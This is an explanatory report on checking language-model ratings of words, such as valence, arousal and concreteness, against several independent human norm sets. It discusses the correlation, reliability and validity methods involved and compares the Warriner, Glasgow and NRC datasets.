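# Validating language models as human-like raters against several independent sets of human norms

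## What a norm set is, and what it means to validate a machine rater

Psychologists and linguists who work with words often need to know how people generally judge them, for example how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. They look this up in a norm set, a published table of average human judgments of one property for many words or other items. More recently, researchers have started asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same judgments and checking the answers against the human tables.

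For *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) had US residents rate lists of about 350 words online, clicking one of nine buttons beside each word to show how they felt while reading it. Raters saw 1 as the happy end of the scale, but the researchers reversed the scale afterwards, so *happiness* averaged 8.48 and *murder* 1.48. These ratings measure valence, how pleasant people judge a word's meaning to be. The project also covered arousal, how stirring the meaning is, and dominance, how powerful or in control. Researchers loosely call any judgment of one item on a numbered scale a Likert rating.

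Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, reused that whole word list, including *happiness*, but used best-worst scaling instead of asking people for numerical ratings. People saw four words at a time and picked the one most associated with happiness, pleasure or hopefulness and the one least associated with them. Given the invented set *happiness*, *hat*, *kitten* and *jail*, most people would presumably pick *happiness* as the most associated and *jail* as the least. Each word appeared in eight different sets of four, and at least six people judged each set. A simple count of the picks gave every word a score between 0 and 1. *Love* scored 1.000 and *nightmare* scored .005.

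The machine's task is more like the one with nine buttons. Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate how reading a word or phrase makes a person feel, from 1 for very negative to 9 for very positive. They gave it three sample words for each end of the scale and told it to answer with only a number. The model returns a digit along with a probability for each possible digit, and the researchers averaged the possible digits, weighting each by its probability.

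So *happiness* can have a valence score from each of three procedures. Validation means checking whether those scores measure the same thing, and whether that is what researchers wanted to measure.

### What the tables are for

For a typical small experiment on emotional words, a researcher might use a norm set to choose forty pleasant and forty unpleasant words that match on arousal, length and frequency. Larger studies put thousands of words into a regression to see which properties speed up or slow down word recognition. Warriner and colleagues also list two other uses of norms. One is sentiment analysis, where a program estimates the mood of a whole text from the scores of its words, and the other is estimating scores for new words from those of related words that people have already rated.

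Norm sets can also be used to grade automatic methods. Mohammad suggests using the best-worst scores this way, and researchers now do so on a very large scale. For *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words on 14 properties from ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

Cost is only part of the reason to use machine ratings instead of human ones, though it is the reason usually given. Warriner and colleagues paid 75 cents for a list that took about 14 minutes, and collected 1,085,998 ratings in eleven weeks. By this report's calculation, that is roughly 3,100 lists and $2,300 in payments, for nearly 14,000 words rated on three properties. It was cheap partly because the pay came to a little over three dollars an hour, but even at several times that wage, it wouldn't be a large research budget.

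Coverage is the better argument for machine ratings. Martínez and colleagues published machine estimates of concreteness, valence and arousal for 126,397 single words and 63,680 multi-word expressions. At 18 human ratings per item and property, the same tables would take more than ten million human judgments (again this reference's own arithmetic). Rating another expression later takes only one more prompt, which for *coughing up blood* gave a concreteness score of 4.85 out of 5.

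Machine norms are useful only if they are accurate. In their practical guide *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) advise against publishing machine norms unless the procedure that produced them has been checked against human data. Even then, they would for now use the machine scores only to extend human datasets.

### Correlation on five words

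Nearly all of this checking uses correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together. The human column below shows the ratings Warriner and colleagues report for five of the words they used to show raters the range of the valence scale. The three model columns are invented, and the correlations were calculated for this report.

| Word | Human | Model A | Model B | Model C |
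|---|---|---|---|---|
| jail | 1.91 | 1 | 1 | 3.96 |
| industry | 5.07 | 2 | 2 | 5.54 |
| hat | 5.69 | 3 | 3 | 5.85 |
| kitten | 7.58 | 8 | 9 | 6.79 |
| free | 8.25 | 9 | 8 | 7.13 |
| **Pearson with human** | | .91 | .89 | 1.00 |
| **Spearman with human** | | 1.00 | .90 | 1.00 |

The Pearson correlation, written $r$, works on distances from the average:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

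The human ratings average 5.70 and Model A's average 4.60. The human rating for *jail* is 3.79 below the human average, and the model's rating is 3.60 below its own average, so the word adds 3.79 × 3.60 = 13.64 to the numerator. All five words together add up to 32.91. The squared distances from the average sum to 24.80 for the human ratings and 53.20 for the model's, and the square root of their product is 36.32. Dividing 32.91 by 36.32 gives a correlation of .91.

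The Spearman correlation is the same calculation done on ranks. If no two words tie, it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a word's two ranks and $n$ is the number of words. Model A puts the five words in exactly the human order, so every $d_i$ is zero and $\rho$ is 1, even though it rates an ordinary *hat* as fairly unpleasant. Model B swaps *kitten* and *free*. Two words are each one rank off, the squared differences sum to 2, and $\rho$ = 1 − 12/120 = .90.

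Model C's ratings are the human ratings halved, plus three. Both correlations are perfect, yet *jail* comes out not far below neutral. Changing the units or compressing the scale affects neither coefficient. That's convenient when one table runs from 1 to 9 and another from 0 to 1, but a reader may wrongly take a correlation of 1.00 to mean that the numbers match.

### What validity adds to correlation

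The terms for describing what such a correlation proves come from mid-century personality and ability testing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume is reflected in test performance. With word norms, the words take the place of the people being tested, and the rating procedure is the test. Arousal is the construct, and the numbers in an arousal table are only scores. Construct validity is the degree to which we are justified in reading the scores as measures of the construct.

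In one of their examples, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the goal is only to predict sweating, that correlation is enough to show how well the test does. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure something else, such as academic ambition. Similarly, a model whose ratings correlate highly with the arousal column of a norm set predicts that column well, but the claim that it measures arousal needs further evidence.

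Convergent validity, which is agreement between different measures of the same construct, is one of several kinds of evidence for the further claim. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, stress that the measures should be independent, and they use independence to distinguish validity from reliability. Reliability is agreement between nearly identical methods, so a norm set is reliable if collecting it again in the same way would give nearly the same result. Validity requires agreement between methods that differ as much as possible. Because independence is a matter of degree, Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions of one continuum.

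Discriminant validity, the less obvious requirement, means that measures of different constructs should not agree too much. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its subtests correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, but each correlated more strongly, at .31 to .48, with the subtest of the same type from a test of general mental alertness. These results made it hard to argue that the test had captured social intelligence as a separate construct.

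In the word norms of Warriner and colleagues, ratings of valence and dominance correlate at .717. They took this as a reason to doubt that the two are independent dimensions of emotion. Mohammad suspected instead that the raters hadn't understood the difference well enough, and found a correlation of .463 for the same words using best-worst choices. The lower correlation gives that suspicion some support but doesn't settle the matter, because the raters also answered different questions. Warriner's raters reported how a word made them feel, while Mohammad's judged what it was associated with.

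Either way, the .717 correlation between human valence and dominance ratings shows how far a correlation can mislead. Suppose a machine cannot judge dominance and returns the human valence ratings when asked for it. Its scores would correlate .717 with the human dominance ratings, which many people would call a respectable result for a machine rater. That result would be evidence of validity only in the weak sense that a valid rater should also score well. Comparing the machine's scores with human ratings of both constructs would expose the copying, because its "dominance" scores would match human valence perfectly.

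Shared method can inflate agreement too. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that some benchmarks with the same task structure or score format agreed more closely with one another than benchmarks for the same concept did. So when a model and humans both rate on a 1-to-9 scale, some of their agreement may come from the shared scale. Agreement between the model's 1-to-9 ratings and human best-worst scores is harder to explain that way.

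Predictive validity is how well scores predict something other than ratings. For Cronbach and Meehl, it meant predicting a criterion that the investigator observes later, as when an employer uses a block puzzle to forecast job performance. With word norms, the criterion is usually behavior, such as reading or response times. For instance, people recognize positive and negative words faster than neutral ones, so valence scores should help predict recognition speed. Conde and colleagues recommend replacing human scores with machine scores in such a prediction and checking whether the machine scores predict the behavior as well as the human scores do.

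When the model disagrees with the human norms, the model is not necessarily wrong. Cronbach and Meehl warn against treating a measure as the truth when a construct lacks a fully adequate criterion. In their example, a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity" turns out to depend partly on the patient having straightened a desk blotter. If a simple test score disagreed with that rating, it wouldn't be obvious that the test was at fault. Human norms do start with an advantage, since arousal is by definition about how people respond and the raters are people. But averages from some twenty raters per word still contain noise, and they depend on the one set of instructions and one scale used to collect them.

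This affects how to read low correlations as well as high ones. Kriegmair and Wulff report average correlations of only .48 to .67 between their models and human norms, and suggest that the models' representations of meaning are partly their own. They may well be right, and they have other evidence, since each model differs consistently from the others on particular words. But the correlations alone can't establish this, because noise in the human norms would lower them even for a perfect rater. Cronbach and Meehl did not expect a single coefficient to express construct validity. They hoped at best for upper and lower bounds on how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct.

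### Three things "human-like" can mean

A researcher who calls a model's ratings human-like may be claiming that the model ranks words in the same order as people do, that it gives them the same numbers, or that it arrives at its judgments in the same way. One of these claims can easily be true without the others. Model C above, for example, ranks the words as people do but gives them different numbers.

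Martínez and colleagues compared GPT-4o's concreteness ratings with human ones for 62,889 multi-word expressions and found Pearson and Spearman correlations of .81 each. But the two sets of scores had visibly different distributions. GPT-4o gave more extreme values than people did, and its scores clustered around whole numbers. The researchers suggest that ranks may be safer to use than raw values. The difference in distribution hardly matters to someone who only wants the thousand most concrete expressions, but it matters a good deal to someone who merges human and machine scores into one table or selects every item above 4.

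The claim about process is the hardest to test. Warriner and colleagues told their raters to go with their first reaction and not think long about any word. Correlating GPT-4o's ratings with the human averages can't show whether anything inside the model corresponds to a first reaction. Mistakes are somewhat more informative. Conde and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 systematically overrated how similar antonyms are, which hints that its process differed from people's. They also point out that psychologists have collected human judgments for some 150 years, and found them useful, without knowing how the brain produces them.

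Correlating a model's ratings with one or more human norm sets mainly tests whether the model puts items in the same order as people do. Pearson's coefficient is also somewhat sensitive to spacing, as Model A's .91 shows, but a researcher who needs the model's values to match the human ones has to compare them directly.

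## Choosing human norm sets and checking that they are independent

Norm sets must be independent for agreement with several to be better evidence than agreement with one, and they are often less independent than they look. Researchers borrow one another's word lists and instructions, partly for convenience and partly to keep their numbers comparable. English has three large sets that cover valence, arousal and dominance. It helps to know who rated the words in each set, and what task they were given, before correlating a model's ratings with it.

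### The three English sets

| | Warriner set (2013) | Glasgow set (2018) | NRC set (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 13,915 | 5,553 | 20,007 |
| Format | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 for valence, arousal and dominance; 1 to 7 for six other properties | best and worst of four |
| Judgments per word and property | mostly 18 to 30 | about 33 | at least 48 |
| Score | average | average | share of best choices minus share of worst choices, rescaled |

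The norms of Warriner and colleagues build on an older set, Bradley and Lang's Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW, 1999), which has ratings for 1,034 words. The newer set includes all but five of these words, which were left out because of a programming error. The team added about a thousand members of everyday categories, such as diseases and occupations. The remaining words are common in subtitles, and at least 70% of people in an earlier study knew them.

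Each list opened with ten ANEW words covering the whole range, so people judging arousal started with words like *statue*, *curious* and *sex*. Some raters evidently misread the valence scale, which put happiness at 1, and rated *jail* as very happy. When someone's ratings correlated negatively with the averages, the team reversed the ratings (about 9% of the data). It then dropped any completed list that still correlated below .10. This was sensible, but it means the published averages come from people partly selected for agreeing with the average.

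*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) collected ratings from 829 native English speakers recruited around the University of Glasgow. Their average age was just under 22, and 72% were women. Each person rated a list of 101 or 150 words on all nine properties, one property at a time, with the properties in random order. The six properties on the shorter scale are concreteness, imageability, familiarity, age of acquisition (when people learned the word), semantic size (how big a thing it refers to) and gender association.

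Of the 5,553 entries, 871 are particular senses of ambiguous words, such as *ball (sphere)* and *ball (dance)*. The other 4,682 are words with no sense label. A researcher should match only these with the other tables, which list *ball* without a sense label.

The Glasgow raters also answered a different question about valence from Warriner's raters, who reported their own feelings. The Glasgow instruction was about the thing the word stands for. Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025) reproduce it with light edits in *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*: "A word is NEGATIVE if it represents something considered bad". In the Warriner norms, *dentist* falls below the median for valence, probably because the word makes people uneasy. Many of those raters would presumably have said yes if asked whether a dentist is something considered good. Kello and colleagues also suspect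 that the Glasgow instructions for arousal and dominance were ambiguous. The dominance instruction, for example, doesn't specify who or what is supposed to be dominant.

Mohammad's best-worst scores make up the National Research Council Canada (NRC) lexicon. Besides the Warriner words, it includes all of ANEW, positive and negative words from other lists, and about a thousand terms common on Twitter. Around a thousand native English speakers from around the world judged each property. Of the 55% who answered a survey about themselves, 63% were men and 70% were 35 or younger. Mohammad answered about 2% of the questions in advance and discarded the work of anyone who got more than a fifth of those wrong.

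Version 2 of this lexicon needs some care because it combines scores collected in two ways. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) enlarged the table to about 55,000 entries, but the new words and phrases don't have best-worst scores. People rated them one at a time on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, and Mohammad averaged and rescaled the ratings before adding them to the 2018 scores. Raters also now had to choose the answer "that most English speakers will agree with", which is closer to predicting a consensus than to reporting a feeling. Mohammad also added competence to the description of dominance.

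Correlating a model with the whole of version 2 therefore mixes two formats and two sets of instructions. Using only the 2018 words limits the comparison to best-worst scores. A comparison limited to words from the Warriner norms needs no further filtering, because the 2018 list already contained all of them.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a rater sees *mold*, *love*, *soup* and *phone*, an example from Hollis and Westbury (2018), in *When is best-worst best?*, and picks *love* as the most pleasant and *mold* as the least. Four words form six pairs, and these two choices put five of them in order:

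- *love* is more pleasant than *soup*, *phone* and *mold*
- *soup* and *phone* are each more pleasant than *mold*

Only the order of *soup* and *phone* remains unknown. Other trials can help determine it, and can also help rank words that never appear together. If *phone* later appears with *bladder*, *balloon* and *glasses*, and the rater picks *bladder* as the least pleasant, then *phone* ranks above *bladder*. Since *love* already ranks above *phone*, this is indirect evidence that *love* ranks above *bladder*, though nobody has compared the two.

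The usual score is simple counting. If $n$ is the number of times people judged a set containing the word, then

$$s = \frac{n_{\text{best}} - n_{\text{worst}}}{n}, \qquad \text{rescaled score} = \frac{s+1}{2}$$

In the NRC lexicon, each word appears in eight sets and each set has at least six judges, so $n$ is at least 48. Suppose $n$ is 48 and people pick *soup* as best 15 times and as worst 3 times (invented numbers). The shares are .3125 and .0625, the difference is .25, and the rescaled score is .625. Mohammad describes the rescaling only as a linear transformation to the interval from 0 to 1. The published arousal scores run from .046 to .990, which fits the formula above. They would run from exactly 0 to exactly 1 if Mohammad had set the lowest word to 0 and the highest to 1.

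Every judgment adds one best choice and one worst choice, so the two cancel out across the whole list. If all words appear equally often, the average score has to be .5. Even a list of only pleasant words would average .5, because raters would still have to pick the least pleasant word in every set.

Scale ratings don't have this constraint. In the Warriner norms the average arousal rating is 4.21, and only 20% of words score above the neutral 5, so most words strike people as fairly calm. Best-worst scores can't show this, so they can be used to check whether a model orders words as people do, but not whether it rates everything as too exciting.

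### Reliability for the same number of judgments

The main argument for best-worst scaling is that it gives more consistent scores for the same amount of work. On a rating scale, one person may give a word a 7 where another would give it an 8, and some people avoid the ends of the scale. Asking people to choose between words prevents both problems.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) tested that claim on 3,207 English terms, about half single words and half short phrases such as *nothing wrong*. US workers judged how positive or negative each term was. For the rating scale, twenty people rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, the researchers made twice as many sets of four as there were terms and had ten people judge each set. Each method therefore used about 64,000 judgments.

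The researchers then split each collection of judgments into random halves a hundred times and correlated the ranks from the two halves. Split-half reliability averaged .98 for best-worst scaling and .95 for the rating scale. The difference was larger with fewer judgments. Best-worst scaling needed three judgments per term to match the reliability of the rating scale with ten.

Best-worst judgments save time, but less than the count of judgments suggests, because each one means reading four words and making two choices. Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't try to measure the mental effort, but timings from other studies allow a rough estimate. Warriner's raters took about 14 minutes for 350 words, or 2.4 seconds each. In Hollis and Westbury's study, online workers took about 3 seconds per set of four words, and laboratory participants took about 4.6, including breaks. At those speeds, ten ratings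 take 24 seconds and three best-worst judgments take 9 to 14 (this report's arithmetic).

Most of the advantage in the full data came from phrases. For single words, the reliabilities were .98 and .96, a difference too small to justify rejecting a norm set made with a rating scale. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as *not hurt*, they were .79 and .17. The two formats' scores for those 83 phrases were essentially uncorrelated (−.05), whereas their scores for single words correlated at .95. Response format is therefore a much greater concern when validating a model's ratings of phrases than when validating its ratings of words.

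Kiritchenko and Mohammad also had workers rate 180 terms twice, from minutes to days apart. In 37% of cases the same person gave a different answer the second time, and those answers differed by 1.27 points on average. They report no comparable figure for repeated best-worst choices, so we can't tell from this study whether individual choices are more consistent than individual ratings.

### Does the format change what people judge?

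A format can be reliable and still measure something slightly different from what researchers intended. Hollis and Westbury examined this by collecting best-worst choices for valence, arousal, concreteness and age of acquisition on 1,040 words, made up of the ANEW list and six fillers. They modelled their instructions closely on those of earlier norms, so the main difference from those norms is the format.

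Undergraduates at the University of Alberta judged valence and age of acquisition in a laboratory. Each of them saw every word once, in 260 sets of four. Online workers in the US and Canada judged the other two properties. No two people saw the same set, and no two words appeared together in more than one set, so each judgment added as much new information as possible.

The researchers then compared the scores with the earlier norms and with lexical decision times, which measure how long people take to decide whether a string of letters is a word. The English Lexicon Project publishes these times for thousands of words, and good norms should help predict them.

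| Property | Format of earlier norms | Best-worst with earlier norms | Best-worst with decision times | Earlier norms with decision times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 9-point scale | .96 | −.265 | −.266 |
| Arousal | 9-point scale | .77 | .164 | .036 |
| Concreteness | 5-point scale | .93 | −.227 | −.206 |
| Age of acquisition | free number | .91 | .66 | .59 |

For valence, the format made almost no difference, though the rating scale did slightly better. Best-worst scores predicted decision times better with one, two or four judgments per word. With eight judgments the two formats did equally well, and with sixteen the ratings did better. The ratings also gave smaller prediction errors for words that people recognize unusually fast or slowly.

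Arousal has the lowest of the four correlations with the earlier ratings (.77), and only its best-worst scores predicted decision times to any real extent. Noise in the ratings could explain both results, because noise lowers every correlation. To test this, Hollis and Westbury repeatedly drew small samples from each dataset and tracked the effect of adding more judgments. If two formats measure the same thing but one is noisier, the noisier one should improve more slowly but reach the same level. More data did not improve the arousal ratings at all, so Hollis and Westbury concluded that the formats were measuring partly different things.

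Hollis and Westbury's suggested explanation is that arousal has several aspects. A person who rates words one at a time may think of fear at one word and of sexual excitement or physical energy at the next. With four words on the screen, the person has to find an aspect that all four share. This explanation is plausible, but Hollis and Westbury arrived at it after seeing the results.

The scoring method could also have caused the differences, since averaging ratings is not the same calculation as scoring choices. To check, Hollis and Westbury sorted the words of the earlier norms into artificial sets of four, drew a rating for each word from the raw data and ranked the four words by those ratings. They then applied five best-worst scoring methods to the rankings. The re-scored arousal ratings correlated with decision times at .044 to .059, compared with .036 for plain averages and .164 for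 real best-worst choices. Re-scored age-of-acquisition norms did slightly worse than averages. The scoring method therefore explains very little of the differences, and the act of choosing among four words is the likelier cause, though Hollis and Westbury call this evidence modest.

Differences between the participants are harder to rule out. The researchers point out that students' valence choices predicted decision times no better than online workers' ratings, while for arousal, a difference appeared even though both groups worked online. This is evidence against a simple difference between laboratory and online participants. Screening also differed. Hollis and Westbury used test questions to exclude about 30% of their online participants, while Warriner and colleagues cleaned their data afterwards. But careless raters mostly add noise, which should average out, so they don't easily explain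 why extra arousal ratings didn't help.

A more serious doubt is whether decision times are a good test of the scores. If people judging one property were swayed by how common a word is, their scores would predict decision times better, because people recognize common words quickly, but would measure the property less well. Hollis and Westbury raise this objection themselves. The advantage of best-worst arousal scores disappeared once they controlled for frequency, word length and several other variables, so some of it may have come from this kind of influence.

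Age of acquisition is a stronger case for best-worst scaling, because best-worst scores still improved the prediction after such controls, while the earlier norms then added nothing. But neither format did better on tests of when children actually know words. For concreteness, the formats differed only when the researchers switched to a task in which people decide whether a word is concrete or abstract. Best-worst scores then explained 2.9% of the variance beyond what the ratings did.

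So the study gives good reason to think that the format affects arousal scores, though it doesn't establish that one format's scores are truer. Hollis and Westbury also compared both sets of scores with the main arousal-related dimension of an older computational model that learns word meanings from text. Best-worst scores correlated with it at −.33 and scale ratings at −.19 (the sign is arbitrary). A system trained on text may therefore match one format's arousal scores more closely, and a researcher who used only that format would overestimate how well the system matches human judgments.

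### A checklist for independence

Hollis and Westbury recommend collecting norms with several formats and several sets of instructions. A researcher who relies on existing norms can only choose among those available, and six questions help with that choice.

- Did different people make the judgments? This is hard to verify for anonymous online workers, but different platforms and years make much overlap unlikely. It also matters within a set. Everyone in the Glasgow study rated all nine properties, so one person's habits can affect both the valence and the dominance column, which complicates tests of discriminant validity.
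- Did they answer different questions? The column heading won't reveal this, so it is necessary to read the instructions. A feeling, a judgment of good or bad and an association are three different things to ask for, even if all three end up in a column called "valence".
- Was the response format different? The Warriner and Glasgow sets both use a nine-point scale for valence, arousal and dominance. Only the NRC set can show whether agreement survives a change of format.
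- Did the instructions describe the property in different words? Here the Warriner and NRC sets do badly. Warriner and colleagues described high arousal as feeling "stimulated, excited, frenzied, jittery, wide-awake, or aroused". Mohammad's question lists arousal, activeness, stimulation, frenzy, jitteriness and alertness.
- Do the raters come from different populations? US residents, people around a Scottish university and English speakers worldwide are reasonably different. Age may matter less than one would expect. In Mohammad's valence data, two raters aged 35 or under made the same choice 56.1% of the time, two older raters 57.6%, and a mixed pair 56.4%.
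- Did the researchers score and clean the data differently? Averages and counted choices are clearly different. Cleaning deserves a look as well, because removing people who disagree with the average makes a norm set look more consistent than its raters were.

A pair of sets doesn't have to pass on every point, but it is useful to know which points it fails. The Warriner and Glasgow sets share a scale and a scoring method, and the Warriner and NRC sets share much of their wording. For valence, the Glasgow and NRC sets differ on all six points, so agreement between them is the hardest to attribute to shared method.

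### What the sets share anyway

Most of what these norm sets share comes from ANEW. Warriner and colleagues call their instructions minor variations on ANEW's, and Mohammad took some describing words from Bradley and Lang. Hollis and Westbury modelled their valence and arousal instructions on Warriner's. If a phrase like "frenzied, jittery" makes people think of nervous arousal more than joyful arousal, all these norms will be biased in the same direction. Their agreement would then partly reflect the wording of a 1999 description, and would be weaker evidence about arousal than it seems.

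The word lists overlap for the same reason. Scott and colleagues found 951 of their words in ANEW and 4,073 in the Warriner norms. The 2018 NRC list includes the whole Warriner list, so those 4,073 words have scores in the Scott, Warriner and NRC sets. Some overlap is necessary because a correlation needs words that both tables contain, and it doesn't make the judgments any less independent. But these three sets consist mainly of words that most people know, so the correlations can't show how a model handles rare or technical ones.

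The choice of words can also raise the correlations. Mohammad deliberately included many terms that express or suggest emotion. People and models can easily rank *love* above *nightmare*, while *hat* and *industry* are harder to order. A list with many extreme words therefore tends to produce higher correlations than a list of ordinary words, even if the rater is equally good at both.

A simple precaution is to calculate every correlation again without the ANEW words, which researchers have studied for decades. At least 3,122 of the 4,073 shared words would remain (again this report's subtraction), enough for a stable correlation. The instructions are harder to deal with. Among these sets, the Glasgow valence instruction differs most clearly from the older wording, because raters judge how good or bad a word is instead of reporting their own feelings.

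## Measuring how well the human sets agree with one another

Mohammad found that the NRC arousal scores correlate at only .615 with those of Warriner and colleagues across the 13,915 words that both sets contain. A model that reproduced one set exactly would therefore correlate at only .615 with the other. Some of this disagreement is noise, which would shrink if more people rated each word. The rest would remain no matter how many people rated them, and it matters more because it means the two sets measure somewhat different things.

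### Estimating the noise

The usual way to estimate noise is split-half reliability, the correlation between scores from two random halves of the judgments. Mohammad averaged this correlation over a hundred random splits.

This correlation understates the reliability of the published scores, which use all the judgments and not just half of them. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

$$R_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

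If the halves correlate at .80, for example, the full set has a reliability of .89. The general version starts from the average correlation $r_1$ between two single raters and gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

Muraki, Abdalla and colleagues (2022), in *Concreteness ratings for 62,000 English multiword expressions*, show how much averaging improves reliability. People rated expressions such as *purchase price* and *chime in* from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). Single raters correlated with one another at only .34, but the averages had a reliability of .84. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same value for 10.4 ratings per expression: (10.4 × .34) / (1 + 9.4 × .34) = .84 (this report's calculation).

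### The highest correlation that noise allows

Suppose that a published average $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and noise unrelated to it. The true score here is just the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give under the same instructions. Reliability is the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from $T$:

$$R_X = \frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\operatorname{var}(X)}$$

A noiseless rater would return $T$ itself. Since the noise is unrelated to $T$, the covariance of $T$ and $X$ is simply the variance of $T$, and the correlation between them is

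$$r_{TX} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(T)\operatorname{var}(X)}} = \sqrt{R_X}$$

This is the ceiling for a noiseless rater. If the second measure $Y$ is noisy too, the ceiling falls to $\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$. Dividing an observed correlation by that ceiling estimates what it would be if neither measure had any noise, a step known as correction for attenuation:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{R_X R_Y}}$$

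The ceiling for a rater with almost no random noise is about the square root of the human ratings' reliability. Muraki's ratings have a reliability of .84, which is the correlation we should expect with a second panel of about ten people, whose averages would be as noisy as the first panel's. GPT-4o, which the researchers set to answer as consistently as possible, has very little noise of that kind, so its ceiling is $\sqrt{.84}$, or about .92. Martínez and colleagues instead compare its correlation of about .8 with the reliability itself and write that it comes close to the maximum. GPT-4o's .81 is a good result, but it is 89% of the ceiling, so its ratings still miss about a fifth of the variance in the true scores (this report's calculation).

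Muraki and colleagues found a correlation above .84 between two human datasets. Their ratings correlated at .86 with a 2014 set of concreteness norms across the 2,928 expressions that appear in both. The comparison with .84 isn't exact, because reliability depends on how much the items differ from one another, and the shared expressions may be more varied than the full list.

### How much of the gap between Warriner and NRC is noise?

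Mohammad reports everything needed to apply the correction to the Warriner and NRC sets, except that it isn't clear whether the reliabilities describe half of the data or all of it. The last three rows of the table, calculated for this report, show how much this matters.

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the sets | .814 | .615 | .326 |
| NRC reliability, as published | .952 | .905 | .906 |
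| Warriner reliability, as published | .914 | .689 | .770 |
| Corrected, reliabilities as published | .87 | .78 | .39 |
| Corrected, only NRC stepped up | .86 | .76 | .38 |
| Corrected, both stepped up | .84 | .70 | .36 |

Mohammad describes splitting the judgments and correlating the halves but doesn't mention a Spearman-Brown correction, so the NRC figures presumably need to be adjusted upward. Warriner and colleagues call their figures split-half reliabilities but don't name a formula.

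Another table in their paper gives a way to check. They split their raters at age 30, which put roughly half of the ratings in each group, and the two groups' averages correlated at .818 for valence, .500 for arousal and .591 for dominance. Adjusting these to the full number of ratings with the Spearman-Brown formula gives .90, .67 and .74, each only slightly below the published reliability. Agreement between men and women, and between people with more and less education, was about as high.

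If the published .689 for arousal were a raw correlation between random halves, dividing the raters by age, sex or education would have to lower agreement to about .5 each time, which is hard to believe because the researchers describe the differences between these groups as quite limited. Warriner's figures have very probably already been adjusted with the Spearman-Brown formula. If so, the row with only NRC stepped up is the right one.

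With those reliabilities, two sets that measured the same thing would correlate at about .94 for valence, .81 for arousal and .86 for dominance. The actual correlations are .81, .62 and .33. So noise explains a good part of the disagreement about arousal, less of the disagreement about valence and very little of the disagreement about dominance.

The correction misses some noise, though, because split-half reliability only picks up noise that differs between the halves. In the NRC data, Mohammad split the judgments within each set of four words, so each word had the same companions in both halves. A word that appeared mostly among very pleasant ones would score too low in both halves, and the reliability wouldn't show it.

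A rough calculation for this report suggests that if all raters agreed perfectly and a word appeared in eight random sets, the chance selection of the other words in those sets would account for about a tenth of the variance in scores. Real raters agree less, so the share should be smaller. Even allowing for the full tenth raises the corrected correlations only to about .91, .80 and .40.

The reported correlations also differ between papers, and the difference is unexplained. Martínez and colleagues compared the same two sets on 13,864 shared words and report .86 for valence and .68 for arousal, higher than Mohammad's .814 and .615. Leaving out 51 words could hardly have caused this, but perhaps the two papers used different versions of a file. Correcting the higher figures gives about .91 and .84, so some disagreement remains whichever figures are used. Recomputing the correlations from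 the downloaded sets would give the exact values.

The reliabilities also show that advice about how many raters to recruit doesn't carry over from one property to another. Conde and colleagues say that most ratings reach a reliability above .9 with 10 to 15 people. The Spearman-Brown formula can be turned round to check this. If an average of $n$ raters has reliability $R$, reaching a reliability of $R^*$ takes

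$$k = n \cdot \frac{R^*/(1-R^*)}{R/(1-R)}$$

raters. Taking Warriner's numbers as about 20 ratings per word, a reliability of .9 would need 17 raters for valence, 54 for dominance and 81 for arousal (this report's arithmetic). A small new human sample can be a good check on a model's valence ratings and a poor one on its arousal ratings.

### Dominance fails before any model is involved

A low correlation between two sets doesn't by itself show a problem with the construct. Campbell and Fiske proposed comparing it with the correlations between different constructs in a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which lists each trait once for every method of measuring it. Here the traits are valence (V), arousal (A) and dominance (D), and the methods are the Warriner (W) and NRC (N) procedures. The matrix below uses Mohammad's figures for the words that the sets share, with the published reliabilities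 in parentheses. Dashes mark cells that Mohammad doesn't report.

| | V, W | A, W | D, W | V, N | A, N | D, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V, W** | (.914) | | | | | |
| **A, W** | −.185 | (.689) | | | | |
| **D, W** | .717 | −.180 | (.770) | | | |
| **V, N** | **.814** | – | – | (.952) | | |
| **A, N** | – | **.615** | – | −.287 | (.905) | |
| **D, N** | – | – | **.326** | .463 | .322 | (.906) |

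The bold figures are the correlations between two measures of the same property. Campbell and Fiske require, at minimum, that these be significantly above zero and large enough to justify looking further. With almost 14,000 words, even .326 is highly significant, but whether it is large enough is a matter of judgment.

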